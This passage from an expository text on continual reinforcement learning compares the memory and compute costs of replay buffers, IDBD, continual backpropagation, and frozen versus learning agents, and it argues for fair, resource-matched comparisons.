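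Memory could matter even more. A buffer of a million observations, each with 100 numbers, holds 100 million numbers, while a network with 100 inputs and two layers of 128 units has only about 29,000 weights. Learned step sizes also take up memory. IDBD stores three numbers for every weight (the weight, its β and its *h*), so a method that stores only the weights could use a network three times as large with the same memory. Continual backpropagation needs much less extra memory because it stores only a utility and an age for each unit.

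A fair test should give each method the same memory and computation per step, and it should also count the effort of finding good settings. Dohare and colleagues searched for the best settings of each algorithm, which an agent already in use can't do. In a position paper on Amii's list, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White argue that researchers often say they use a simulator as a stand-in for learning in the real world, but then adopt methods that only make sense for getting a high score in the simulator.

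Comparisons between frozen and learning agents should also account for computing power. By Sharifnassab and colleagues' count, their agent needs at least 14 operations per weight at every step, and only two of those compute the output. It also runs a second network of about the same size to predict returns. A frozen agent needs neither the learning nor the second network, so with the same computing power, its policy network could be about 14 times as large. In *Forager*, Tang and colleagues stopped their agents from learning but didn't use the saved computation to make them larger. Their comparison shows how much learning helped those agents, but a larger frozen agent might have done better than either the learning or the frozen ones.
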